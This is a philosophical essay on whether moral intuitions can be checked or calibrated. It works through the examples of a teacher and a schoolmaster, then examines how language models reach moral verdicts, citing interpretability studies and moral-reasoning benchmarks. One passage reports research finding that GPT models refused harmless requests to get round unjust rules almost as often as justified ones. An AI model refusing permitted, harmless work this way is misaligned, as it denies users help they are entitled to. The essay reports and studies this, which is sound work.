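In *The Authority of Affect*, Mark Johnston (2001) argues that ethics needs a felt response too. His first example is a letter of recommendation, which is unconvincing if it contains only standard praise, because a true admirer would have noticed something particular about the person. He argues that we can see the specific ways in which a person or situation is appealing or repellent only if we respond with appropriate feeling. Without it, we are "aspect-blind", and the world looks more neutral than it is. We can reason from judgements about such values, but reasoning cannot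 produce those judgements. On his view, feeling reveals value that was already there. Johnston therefore does not confine the aesthetic to museums and national parks, and holds that something like it is a central part of ethical life.

Johnston's opponent, the projectivist, says that the world is neutral and that we project our feelings onto it. Perhaps our ancestors came to feel disgust at rotting carcasses because this helped them avoid infection, and so carcasses look disgusting to us although they are not disgusting in themselves. Johnston replies that the same facts fit another story, in which creatures that could sense what really is disgusting survived better because some disgusting things were infectious. He does not think it matters that vultures would disagree, since they may be responding to something in the carcass that we cannot discern. Our feelings also often make our later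 desires and actions intelligible to us, and Johnston thinks they can do this because they reveal something worth wanting.

If Johnston is right, training can do more than improve the teacher's accuracy, because it can let her see a specific cruelty that an indifferent colleague would miss. But this depends on the word "appropriate". The schoolmaster's contempt also presents the child from across the river as repellent in a specific way, and it makes his own harshness intelligible to him. Johnston says that explanations which debunk some of our feelings assume that others are sound. That is a good reply to someone who would dismiss all feelings, but it does not tell us which to keep. His examples are also more persuasive for charm than for justice. A person who has never been charmed may well not know what charm is, but someone who feels nothing for the boy can still understand that the colleague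 broke a promise to him.

### Taking another person's word

Philosophers have found moral testimony awkward too, although Wollheim did not. In an example by Alison Hills, Eleanor has always eaten meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a normally trustworthy friend and accepts the friend's view that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but Eleanor lacks moral understanding because she could not explain the reasons or apply them to a new case. She resembles the walker who believes that the valley is beautiful but has not yet seen it. In both aesthetics and ethics, testimony can apparently justify a belief, but it can't replace one's own response or understanding.

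The practical difference is that moral questions often can't wait. The walker loses nothing by suspending judgement until she arrives. If the head refused to believe that anyone had been cruel until he had felt the cruelty himself, children would suffer for his scruples. For the same reason he may have to rely on someone whose moral judgement he trusts, whereas nobody has to have an opinion about a sonata by Monday. (Whether a language model could be such an adviser depends on further facts about its training.)

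### Lasting agreement in morals

Agreement over centuries is a worse standard in ethics than in art. If Hume is right, a poem is good partly because it is fit to please people who attend to it properly, so lasting pleasure is close to what we want to measure. Long approval does not help make an act right. People in many societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, and those who approved of it often benefited from it, whereas a reader wrongly taught to admire a dull epic wastes a little time and has good reason to notice that he is bored.

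Even the existing agreement may be shallower than it looks. Hume points out that words such as "charity" already imply praise, so someone who recommends charity adds hardly anything to what the word means. The schoolmaster and the families across the river could agree for generations that insolence is bad and fairness is good, but they would still disagree about whether a child who answers back is insolent or is asking for fair treatment. The schoolmaster's village could keep its own answer for centuries without asking any such children what they meant.

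## How rapid judgements are checked

The teacher and the schoolmaster are equally sure of their verdicts, and each could find colleagues or neighbours who agree, so we need some other test to know which of them to trust. We can test a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, which we know is at 0°C. If it reads zero, we have some reason to trust it in the bath, where we don't already know the temperature. It is less clear what known case we could use to test a moral judge.

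### The missing answer key

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) observes that philosophers who adjust their theories to fit their intuitions are treating those intuitions as scientists treat observations. But scientists can defend their observations by testing their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thinks the proper response was to point the telescope at things of known size, shape and distance and see what it distorted. He calls this calibration, and denies that anyone can do it for philosophical intuitions.

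Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the conditions that Cummins places on an answer key for testing intuitions. It must tell us about the right subject. It must not come from the intuitions we are testing, or from another source that needs testing, such as the intuitions of experts. It also must not consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because then the test would be pointless. Cummins thinks that only a complete theory of the subject could meet these conditions. But anyone who had such a theory could use it to answer every question, so he concludes that we can calibrate intuitions only when we no longer need them.

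That conclusion doesn't hold for rapid judgements. A hospital can check a nurse's sense that a baby is infected against a blood test, and her sense is still useful because the test takes longer. Similarly, the teacher has a few seconds to decide whether to interrupt a lesson. Even if she had a complete and correct moral theory, she could hardly consult it in that time, so it would help her to know how often her quick verdicts matched it. But Cummins's problem remains as long as nobody has the theory.

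One reply is to use easy cases anyway. Suppose the head plays the teacher recordings of twenty savage jokes and twenty harmless ones, all of which he thinks any decent person would classify the same way. Cummins would call this pointless because she will agree with everyone else, but the head doesn't know that until he asks her. If he gave the schoolmaster the same test and included some pupils from across the river, he might well discover a serious fault in the schoolmaster's judgement.

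Passing a test is less informative than failing it, because success on the tested cases may not carry over to others. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that Galileo's telescope had been shown to work on towers and other objects on earth, not on craters, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited the difference. Similarly, a teacher who recognises a savage joke may still misjudge a joke that made the victim laugh. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) think that Cummins overlooked extrapolative calibration, their term for extending trust from tested cases to untested ones. They found no good way of doing this for philosophers' intuitions at the time, though they thought one might emerge. Irikefe thinks that philosophers can already meet the challenge.

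Irikefe also objects that Cummins's conditions would rule out testing eyesight. An eye specialist tests a patient's sight with a chart, but relies on his own eyes to read it. If a colleague has tested his eyes, she relied on hers, and eventually we must accept eyes that nobody has tested. Brian Weatherson suggests that we can check the senses against one another, whereas intuitions do not seem to divide into kinds in this way. Irikefe answers that touch and hearing are untested too, so by Cummins's standard, checking one sense against another is like using one untested thermometer to test another.

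He is right that the standard is too strict, but comparing two untested thermometers can be worthwhile if they work differently. For example, one may use mercury and the other the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. They are unlikely to have the same faults, so their agreement over a wide range of temperatures is evidence that both are roughly right. We can therefore check one source without a perfect answer key if we have a second that is unlikely to share its faults.

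Moral judgements can provide such a source to a limited extent. The teacher can compare her rapid verdict with the one she reaches after thinking about it for an evening, which removes the effect of haste but perhaps not the effect of her dislike of the colleague. She can imagine a friend making the same joke, which should reduce the effect of the dislike. Or she can consult a principle she accepted before she met either of them. But all three checks may reflect the same upbringing.

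Avner Baz, another critic whom Irikefe discusses, thinks that everyday judgements have an advantage over philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases because mistakes in them have consequences. If you misperceive the world, you may walk into a wall, but if you misjudge a philosopher's story, you risk only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". The teacher's verdict does have consequences, since her colleague will complain if she accuses him unfairly. Irikefe replies that having something at stake can make people less accurate. He cites a survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults a photograph of a half-empty crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration and one of a full crowd at Barack Obama's, and asked which showed more people. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters picked the half-empty one, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. Consequences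 improve judgement only if they depend on whether it is correct, and the teacher's colleague may complain just as loudly when she is right.

### Finding out what the judge noticed

The interviews that recovered the neonatal nurses' signs of infection suggest another check, in which researchers break a verdict that nobody can examine into several claims they can test separately. Once researchers have named a sign, a hospital can count how many infected and healthy babies show it. As Kahneman and Klein point out, even a careful interview only lets researchers infer which signs an expert used. Test results are therefore better evidence that a sign indicates infection than nurses' agreement about it.

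A few of the signs the nurses used were the opposite of those in adults, so anyone who checked their judgements against the adult signs would have marked some correct judgements wrong. The head would run the same risk if he tested the teacher against the school's code of conduct. Whenever she noticed a kind of cruelty that the code leaves out, he would count it as a mistake, and he would have nothing like a blood test to show that she was right.

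The method could work for the teacher's judgement of shame much as it did for the nurses. Suppose an interviewer finds that she responded to the boy's late laugh, his hands and her colleague's tone of voice. The head then compares a year of her reports with what the pupils said afterwards. The laugh and the hands predicted shame but the tone of voice did not, so she learns to ignore it. She cannot use the pupils' accounts in the same way to find out which features make a joke wrong. The interviewer may also have missed a cue that the teacher used but could not recall.

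### Repeating cases and modelling the judge

The head can also show the teacher the same recordings twice. The number of times she changes her verdict would give a minimum for how many errors she makes, as in the experiments on philosophers. To find out what is influencing her verdicts, he needs a model of how she judges.

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the people had. Goldberg's 1970 study went further by deriving formulas from the answers of 29 clinicians, who had judged 861 patients from a personality test with 11 scales. Goldberg used multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result, to find the weight each clinician gave to each scale. The formulas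 were more accurate than the clinicians when both were checked against independent classifications of the patients. Kahneman and Klein write that a large meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth supports both this finding and the explanation that people apply their own weights inconsistently.

Suppose the head does the same with the teacher's verdicts on 200 recordings, and this formula fits them best:

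score = 3A + 2B + C

A is 1 if the joke is about something the pupil cannot help, B is 1 if the pupil laughs late, and C is 1 if the teacher dislikes the person who made the joke. Otherwise each is 0. She condemns a joke if its score is 4 or more.

| Joke | Who made it | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a stammer, late laugh | A friend | 5 | Wrong |
| About a stammer, prompt laugh | A colleague she dislikes | 4 | Wrong |
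| About a stammer, prompt laugh | A friend | 3 | Acceptable |
| About a football team, late laugh | A colleague she dislikes | 3 | Acceptable |

The second and third jokes differ only in who made them, so her dislike determines the verdict. She might never have discovered this by examining her reactions one at a time, because each seemed to be about the pupil. If she agrees that her dislikes should not matter, she can remove C from the formula. Jokes about a stammer that get a prompt laugh will then score 3 regardless of who makes them, and she must decide whether that is enough to condemn them, because the formula doesn't set the threshold.

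Goldberg could show that his models were more accurate because he already knew how the patients had been classified, but the head can show only that the formula is more consistent than the teacher. Greater consistency isn't always an improvement, since a formula based on the schoolmaster's verdicts would give a large weight to living across the river. The schoolmaster might let a child off on a cheerful day, but the formula's verdict would still go against her. The formula would also leave out anything the head had not thought to include, such as whether a pupil had written the joke himself.

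### What disagreement shows

It may be better to compare the teacher with other judges. In *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, Killoren (2010) asks only whether there is good reason to think that following moral intuition is no better than tossing a coin. Disagreement between two people, or between one person's intuitions on different occasions, might seem to provide such a reason.

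Suppose the teacher and an equally experienced colleague separately judge 100 jokes and disagree about 20. Their verdicts are far from random, since two people tossing coins would disagree about 50. One of them must be wrong about each of the 20, so they make at least ten mistakes each on average. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, we can estimate how often they are right. Let p be the chance that each of them is right about a joke. They disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives p ≈ 0.89 or p ≈ 0.11. The disagreement rate alone can't show whether each is right about 89% of the time or only 11%.

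We would need other evidence to rule out the lower figure. It seems absurd for experienced teachers judging jokes, but less absurd for two schoolmasters from the same village judging children from across the river. The schoolmasters learned from the same elders, so their mistakes would not be independent, and they might agree about every child while being wrong about most of them.

A judge also has to decide how to respond when others disagree with her. According to the Equal Weight View, if you disagree with someone as well placed to judge as you are, you should give that person's opinion as much weight as your own. If this is right, persistent disagreement among equally good moral judges should make them all much less confident. Killoren rejects this argument against intuition by objecting to the Equal Weight View.

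Someone who accepts the view must still decide who counts as equally well placed. If twenty years of teaching is enough, the schoolmaster qualifies. If the teacher excludes him because his verdicts are appalling, she is using her own verdicts to choose her critics. She would do better to exclude him because he never asks children what happened, a fault she can identify without knowing whose verdicts are right. When a colleague she can't exclude disagrees with her, she can ask what he saw and may learn a fact she lacked. For example, he may have been sitting at the front and seen the boy pass a note to the teacher before the joke.

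### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method of checking moral judgements against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents it as Rawls's response to the worry that people's beliefs may depend on accidents of history and personality. In its wide form, a person tries to make their considered moral judgements, moral principles and relevant background theories cohere, a list that Rettig quotes from Norman Daniels in *Reflective Equilibrium*.

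The teacher could start that evening with her judgements that the joke about the stammer was wrong and that a joke she made last year about another boy's football team was fine. She first tries the principle that a teacher should never joke at a pupil's expense. It explains the first judgement but conflicts with the second, so she narrows it. The new principle, that a teacher should never joke about something a pupil cannot help, fits both judgements.

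Then she remembers a very tall boy who joked about his height and enjoyed it when teachers joined in. He could not help being tall, but she can't believe the teachers wronged him. She revises the principle again and now thinks it is wrong to get a laugh by shaming a pupil who cannot object without making things worse for himself.

Next she brings in a background belief, that children often laugh along to hide their shame, which makes her reconsider the football joke. The boy laughed at the time, but she recalls that he stopped wearing his team's scarf the next day. When she asks him about it, he says he felt humiliated. She had twice changed her principle to fit her judgements, but this time she keeps the principle and gives up her judgement that the joke was fine.

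Her verdict on the colleague is also easier to check now, because she knows which facts would change her mind. In the lesson she knew only that something was wrong. Under her principle, he did wrong if he sprang the joke on the boy, but not if they had rehearsed it together and the boy enjoyed it.

The schoolmaster can follow the same steps. Most of the children from across the river strike him as insolent, but one girl seems polite. His principle is that insolent children deserve harsh treatment, and his background theory is that all the children from across the river are insolent. The girl doesn't fit the theory, so he looks for an explanation and decides that her politeness is a cunning form of insolence. His beliefs now agree, but he made them agree by giving up his only sound judgement. His prejudices are more consistent and harder to correct, since he can now count good manners as evidence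 against a child.

Making the method of reflective equilibrium more exact would not help the schoolmaster, because a person could follow an exact procedure perfectly and still start from the schoolmaster's commitments. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, responds to critics who doubt that anyone can state the method clearly. It presents a formal model whose main components are a person's commitments and a theory that systematises them.

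### Whose judgements people collect

In *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, Jaggar and Tobin (2024) argue that the reliability of intuitions depends on who collects them and from whom. The schoolmaster might have done better if he had included the girl's judgements as well as his own. Consistency is not enough to show that intuitions are reliable, since paranoid people and members of cults often tell consistent stories. Wide agreement is not enough either, because people in different societies may agree because of dispositions they share through evolution or similar upbringings, neither of which makes them right.

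Jaggar and Tobin give examples of philosophers who asked too few people. G. E. Moore, an influential Cambridge philosopher, relied on a small circle of friends, and did not ask the servants, when he decided what was good in itself. Elizabeth Anderson, whom they cite, thinks this explains why he overlooked things that many other people value, such as meaningful work and freedom. Hastings Rashdall, an Oxford philosopher, wrote that the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people must give way to a higher life for far fewer white men. He thought that "probably no one will hesitate" to agree, which he could hardly have thought if he had counted the people whose well-being he proposed to sacrifice.

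Jaggar and Tobin think morality could not get started without intuitions, so they do not conclude that we should ignore them. But they hold that intuitions are evidence only after people have selected and refined them by just methods. Such methods give everyone concerned a fair chance to develop an intuition, express it and be understood. They also argue that people with little power may be the first to sense an injustice that suits everyone else. In the school, this would mean hearing from pupils, especially those who seldom complain.

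This check catches mistakes that a group of teachers would share, but it has two limitations. First, pupils have interests and prejudices too, and a class may agree that a boy with a stammer is funny. Jaggar and Tobin accept that even the most comprehensive survey would show only what people believe, not whether they are right. Second, to decide which methods are just, we must already rely on some moral judgements. This is not a problem if those judgements are less doubtful than the ones we are checking. For example, it seems clearer that one should listen to a child before deciding what he deserves than that this child deserves to be shamed.

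### Where a judgement came from

Instead of comparing verdicts, we can ask what caused them. Greene's brain scans suggested that people react more emotionally to the push in the footbridge dilemma than to the switch. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argued in 2005 that if this explains why people judge the two cases differently, philosophers may not need to look for a moral difference between them. We can state the argument like this:

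1. People judge the push more harshly than the switch because it involves killing someone at close quarters, which arouses stronger emotion.
2. Whether a killing happens at close quarters makes no moral difference.
3. The difference in people's verdicts is therefore no evidence that the push is morally worse.

Selim Berker replies that the second premise is the moral one, and no brain scan could establish it. The scans are relevant at most to the first. Someone who thinks that killing a person with one's own hands is especially bad can accept every scientific finding and still reject the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that cognitive science can reveal what influences a moral judgement, but that we have to make a further moral judgement to decide which influences distort it.

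Killoren considers two ways of reading Singer's argument without the second premise. The first says that emotions cannot be evidence of what is wrong because they do not make anything wrong. Killoren calls this argument "horrible", since a thermometer does not make anything hot either, yet it gives evidence of heat. The second says that emotions are bad evidence because they so often mislead us. For instance, many people are disgusted by the sight of open-heart surgery, though nothing is wrong with the surgery. But Killoren notes that their disgust doesn't make the surgery seem morally wrong to them, while their reaction to the push does make the push seem wrong. The two emotions must therefore differ in some way, and that difference may affect whether they are evidence.

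Berker's point limits arguments from origin but doesn't make them useless. A judge may need an experiment to find out that her dislike of a colleague is affecting her verdicts, as the formula in the example revealed, even though she needs none to know that her dislike has no bearing on whether he was cruel. Both these arguments and Greene's demand for a good trainer are strongest when the judge already accepts the moral premise. A teacher who discovers that she learned from her colleagues' laughter what counts as harmless will probably agree that their laughter was a bad guide. Singer's argument has less force because many of his opponents think that how one kills a person matters.

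Another reply is harder for a rapid judge to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who condemns teasing dogs with treats because a dog once bit him when he refused to share a sandwich. That history explains his belief, but he can justify it by saying that disappointed dogs suffer. If the reason is good, it doesn't matter how he came by the belief. The teacher at the back of the classroom can't yet state a reason, so if somebody shows that her verdict has a disreputable cause, she must find the reason or rely on other evidence that her judgement is sound.

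Killoren expects that psychologists will rarely discredit moral intuition just by describing how it works. Whatever produces our intuitions must produce ones that seem plausible to us, so it will appear to be working well. He recognises that this is no evidence that it is reliable. The schoolmaster would also think that the mechanism that produced his contempt was working well.

### Noticing the warning signs

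The checks described so far require recordings, other people or at least an evening. Hutton describes warning signs, such as an odd mood or other people's reactions, that a judge can heed on the spot by withholding judgement whenever one appears. He calls an emotion fitting if its object has the quality the emotion attributes to it, as when someone is indignant about an act that is in fact wrong.

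The argument starts with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira both see well by day, when 99 per cent of their visual experiences are accurate, but badly at night, when only half are. Each has 500 experiences by day and 500 at night. Amina believes all of them and is right 74.5 per cent of the time. Saira believes only what she sees by day and is right 99 per cent of the time. Their eyes are equally unreliable, but Saira treats darkness as a defeater, a reason not to trust what she sees, which leaves her with no opinion about half of it.

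For emotions, Hutton's signs also include feelings of doubt and conflicts with other beliefs. In his next example, 800 of Amina's 1,000 ethical emotions are fitting and 200 are not. She feels embarrassed, or bad in a similar way, about 160 of the unfitting emotions and 40 of the fitting ones. If she withholds judgement in all 200 of these cases, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, which makes her right 95 per cent of the time, up from 80. If feelings of doubt lead her to set aside another 32 unfitting emotions and 8 fitting ones, the figure rises to 98.9 per cent.

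Hutton remarks that the second-order feelings are no more reliable than the emotions they accompany, since each kind is wrong one time in five. This makes the improvement look easier than it is, because it also depends on how many unfitting emotions these feelings catch. In his example, embarrassment catches four in five of Amina's unfitting emotions, and doubt then catches four in five of the rest. Suppose instead that embarrassment is just as accurate when it occurs but occurs only 50 times, with 40 unfitting emotions and 10 fitting ones. Amina would then form 790 true beliefs and 160 false ones, and be right only 83 per cent of the time. Hutton gives reasons for optimism about how many unfitting emotions would be caught, but no measurements.

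Paying attention to the signs would make some people's judgements less accurate. Suppose only 200 of the schoolmaster's 1,000 reactions to children from across the river are fitting. He is ashamed of 160 of the fitting reactions, because he thinks he has gone soft, and of 40 of the unfitting ones. If he withholds judgement whenever he feels ashamed, he keeps 40 fitting reactions and 760 unfitting ones. Only 5 per cent of his beliefs would then be true, compared with 20 per cent if he had ignored his shame. Hutton accepts that people whose emotions are severely out of line with ethical truth cannot gain ethical knowledge in the way his account describes.

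Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a problem even for better people. Doubt helps only if people feel it more often when they are wrong. If the teacher's certainty is as uninformative as Kahneman's was about officer candidates, trusting only the verdicts she feels sure of would leave her with fewer verdicts but the same proportion of mistakes.

The finding casts less doubt on the signs that don't depend on how sure she feels, such as knowing that she slept badly or remembering that she laughed when a friend made a similar joke. Another person's reaction may be an even better sign. Hutton calculates that if two people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of getting a warning about an unfitting emotion, at least one of them will get it 99.75 per cent of the time. That figure wouldn't apply to the schoolmaster and his neighbours if, as is probable,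 they miss the same things as he does.

The teacher could test whether feeling doubtful, embarrassed or out of sorts is a useful warning that her judgement may be mistaken. For a term, whenever a joke struck her as humiliating, she would write down whether she had any of these feelings before speaking to the pupil. If she was mistaken about the pupil's shame more often when she had noted such a feeling, she would have reason to heed these warnings in future. If she was mistaken equally often without one, she would do better to ask the pupil every time, even when she felt certain. She would have no such record of her mistakes about whether the joke was wrong.

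## How language models reach moral verdicts and how stable these are

If the head of the school cannot make up his mind about the joke, he could describe it to a large language model, a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and get a verdict within seconds. The program has no classroom experience, and probably nobody at the company that built it wrote a rule about jokes, so the verdict must come from what the program learned in training. Researchers can examine that learning more closely than the teacher's, because they can look inside the program and ask it the same question sixty times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

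### From predicted words to a verdict

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A series of layers then revises these lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier words. The model uses the final list for the last word to calculate a probability for every word that could come next. If "justified" gets a higher probability than "wrong", we can call that a favourable verdict. To write a longer answer, the model picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

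Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written. A drastically simplified version shows the principle. Suppose that sentences about mocking a child can end only in "wrong" or "fine". Let p be the probability the model gives to "wrong", and let y be 1 when the writer actually put "wrong" and 0 when the writer put "fine". After each sentence, training changes the model's score for "wrong" by

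α(y − p)

where α is a small positive number and p rises and falls with the score. If seven writers in ten put "wrong", p will settle near 0.7. This correction has the same form as the one for the teacher's feeling, α(r − V), because both depend on the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. But r was a pupil's distress, while y is only what somebody wrote. A real model also adjusts billions of numbers together, so a sentence about mocking a child can affect its later verdict on teasing a colleague.

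In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose group has tested many models, says that models clearly gain some deep moral understanding from predicting text. He finds this puzzling because the text also contains so much bad moral reasoning. It is even more puzzling if models only copy the proportions in their training text, because they would then defend cruelty as often as people do.

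A second stage of training, called post-training, may be part of the answer. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to give the preferred kind more often. In another, developers write principles and train the model to criticise and revise its own responses using them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its written principles a constitution. Lazar describes a theory that a model trained only to predict text can imitate billions of different characters, and that post-training makes one of them prominent.

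Lazar and two colleagues found signs of this second stage when they asked models for help getting round unjust or absurd rules, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not a refusal was justified. Grok, from xAI, mostly helped in both kinds of case, while Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing the two. Lazar blames post-training for the GPT models' refusals. He may be right, but comparing different companies' models can't establish this, because the models differ in other ways too.

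In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues, including the philosopher Regina Rini, presented Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgements to give a short verdict on any act a user described. General-purpose models can now give plausible verdicts without this special training.

Many recent models can either answer at once or write out some reasoning first. They produce both the reasoning and the verdict by predicting one word at a time, and each new word can depend on those already written. A model that has listed the boy's interests and the colleague's intentions can therefore take both into account when it answers. However, the written reasons may not determine the verdict. Haidt's participants raised the same doubt when they offered reasons that the story had already ruled out.

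### How far the likeness to human judgement goes

A model's immediate verdict resembles the teacher's in some ways. Both are shaped by many earlier cases, and both are reached without explicit reasoning. Any reasons the model or the teacher gives afterwards are a separate response, which may or may not reveal what produced the verdict.

The model differs from the teacher at the start of the process. She has to notice a late laugh among everything that thirty children are doing, whereas the model can consider it only after the head types "he laughed a little late". Lazar remarks that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. For this reason, his group is now testing models on 190 video clips, though it has no human baseline for comparison.

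The teacher may also be corrected by the pupil she misjudges, whereas in the first stage of training a model is corrected by a writer who may never have met the people in the story, and in post-training by raters or a document. The teacher's verdict often comes with an emotional reaction. Researchers disagree about whether anything in a model functions as an emotion, but experiments on the stability of its verdicts show that a model can respond to emotional words.

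### Looking for morality inside the model

A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to moral ideas. Many use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. To find a direction for care, they can average the hidden states for many stories about care and subtract the average for other stories.

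Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this in 14 models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-7B, each before and after post-training. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and the directions separated the posts in ways that fit the labels. The pattern arose during pretraining, and post-training altered parts of it. When Yu and colleagues added a direction to a model's hidden states, its answers shifted as they predicted. This is stronger evidence than the separation alone, because a model might contain information about care that has no effect on what it writes.

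In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared such directions for six moral concerns in three small models, OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The directions were distinct but had something in common. Their average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.26, equivalent to an angle of 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions would coincide if the models only detected that a text was about morality, and would be perpendicular if the models represented the six concerns as unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson allows that the common part might be emotional force rather than morality. The study also used only 32 pairs of training sentences for each concern.

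The same doubt applies more widely. A sentence about mocking a child differs from a neutral one in several ways at once. It raises a moral matter, prompts a verdict on what somebody did, and may contain a word such as "morally". Liga and colleagues tried to separate these features. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a word or so, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. Liga and colleagues ran these pairs, with and without the word "morally", through 14 models with published parameters. The 14 were seven models, each before and after post-training: three from the Qwen2.5 family (3, 7 and 14 billion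 parameters), two from Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), one from Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and Google's Gemma (2 billion).

Liga and colleagues' main method was to run the model on "mocking" with one attention head's output replaced by the output it had produced for "comforting", and measure how far the verdict moved. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, the researchers had already picked out the ten heads that seemed most involved in moral verdicts. If these heads were specifically moral, they should account for more of the effect in the moral pairs than in the pairs about hedges and manners. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" present and 0.90 without it.

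Disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23 per cent of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair when the word "morally" was present, but it also removed 28 per cent of the preference in the non-moral pairs. On 400 short moral scenarios that other researchers had written, disabling them removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. Without the word "morally", the heads were just as involved when something merely good or bad happened to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle, so they seem to be involved in evaluation in general.

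Another kind of component, called a feature, responded mainly to the cue word "morally". Features come from a large learned set, and researchers can approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as for a moral phrase, provided that the prompt ended in "is morally". Without that word they were nearly inactive, even for moral phrases. Anyone who had tested them only on prompts containing "morally" would have wrongly concluded that they detected moral content.

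The models do hold some information specific to moral content. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard each phrase fell under, the models agreed with the human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight smaller models tested, and weakened other verdicts by less or not at all. So these models mostly condemn a cruel remark and a botched hedge by the same means, although they contain information that only the remark is a moral matter. This may fit the view of Haidt, who modelled moral intuition on aesthetic judgement. Using the same means is not an objection to the verdicts, since a thermometer also works the same way in soup and in bathwater. But the experiment measured next-word probabilities, the most immediate verdict a model can give, in fairly small models. Larger models that reason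 first may work differently.

### Scores on philosophers' criteria

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests moral analysis instead of bare verdicts. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each dilemma, philosophers listed criteria for a good analysis and weighted each one. If the teacher's case were included, one criterion might be that the answer considers whether the boy laughed to hide his shame. A model writes an open answer, and a second model judges whether it meets each criterion. Strong models score only about 60 to 75 per cent.

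Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the philosophers had to list everything a good analysis might include, whereas the models had to write one analysis, and a sensible answer leaves things out. They therefore asked seven models to write their own criteria for 100 of the cases. They used the benchmark's judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, to measure how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

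| Model | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's own list | Score for an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers do, and that the benchmark understates this ability, partly because of how the philosophers wrote their criteria. In 5,181 cases where a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, they scored the same answer against both. The answer met the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time and the philosopher's version 81.4 per cent. The philosophers tended to add demands, for instance that an answer both mention a consideration and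 explain how it affects the conclusion.

Under the benchmark's instructions, each criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites. After 44 per cent of the criteria were changed, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

Higher scores were to be expected, because more answers will satisfy a more general criterion. After the rewriting, the very small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. In the table, Llama 3.1 8B also covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge for this task. But the task may have become too easy to distinguish a good moral analyst from a mediocre one. A list of honesty,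 dignity, consequences and trust will cover much of what matters in almost any dilemma, and a person could write it without being able to say which consideration should take priority. The open answers may be a better test of that ability, and the small models do much worse on them.

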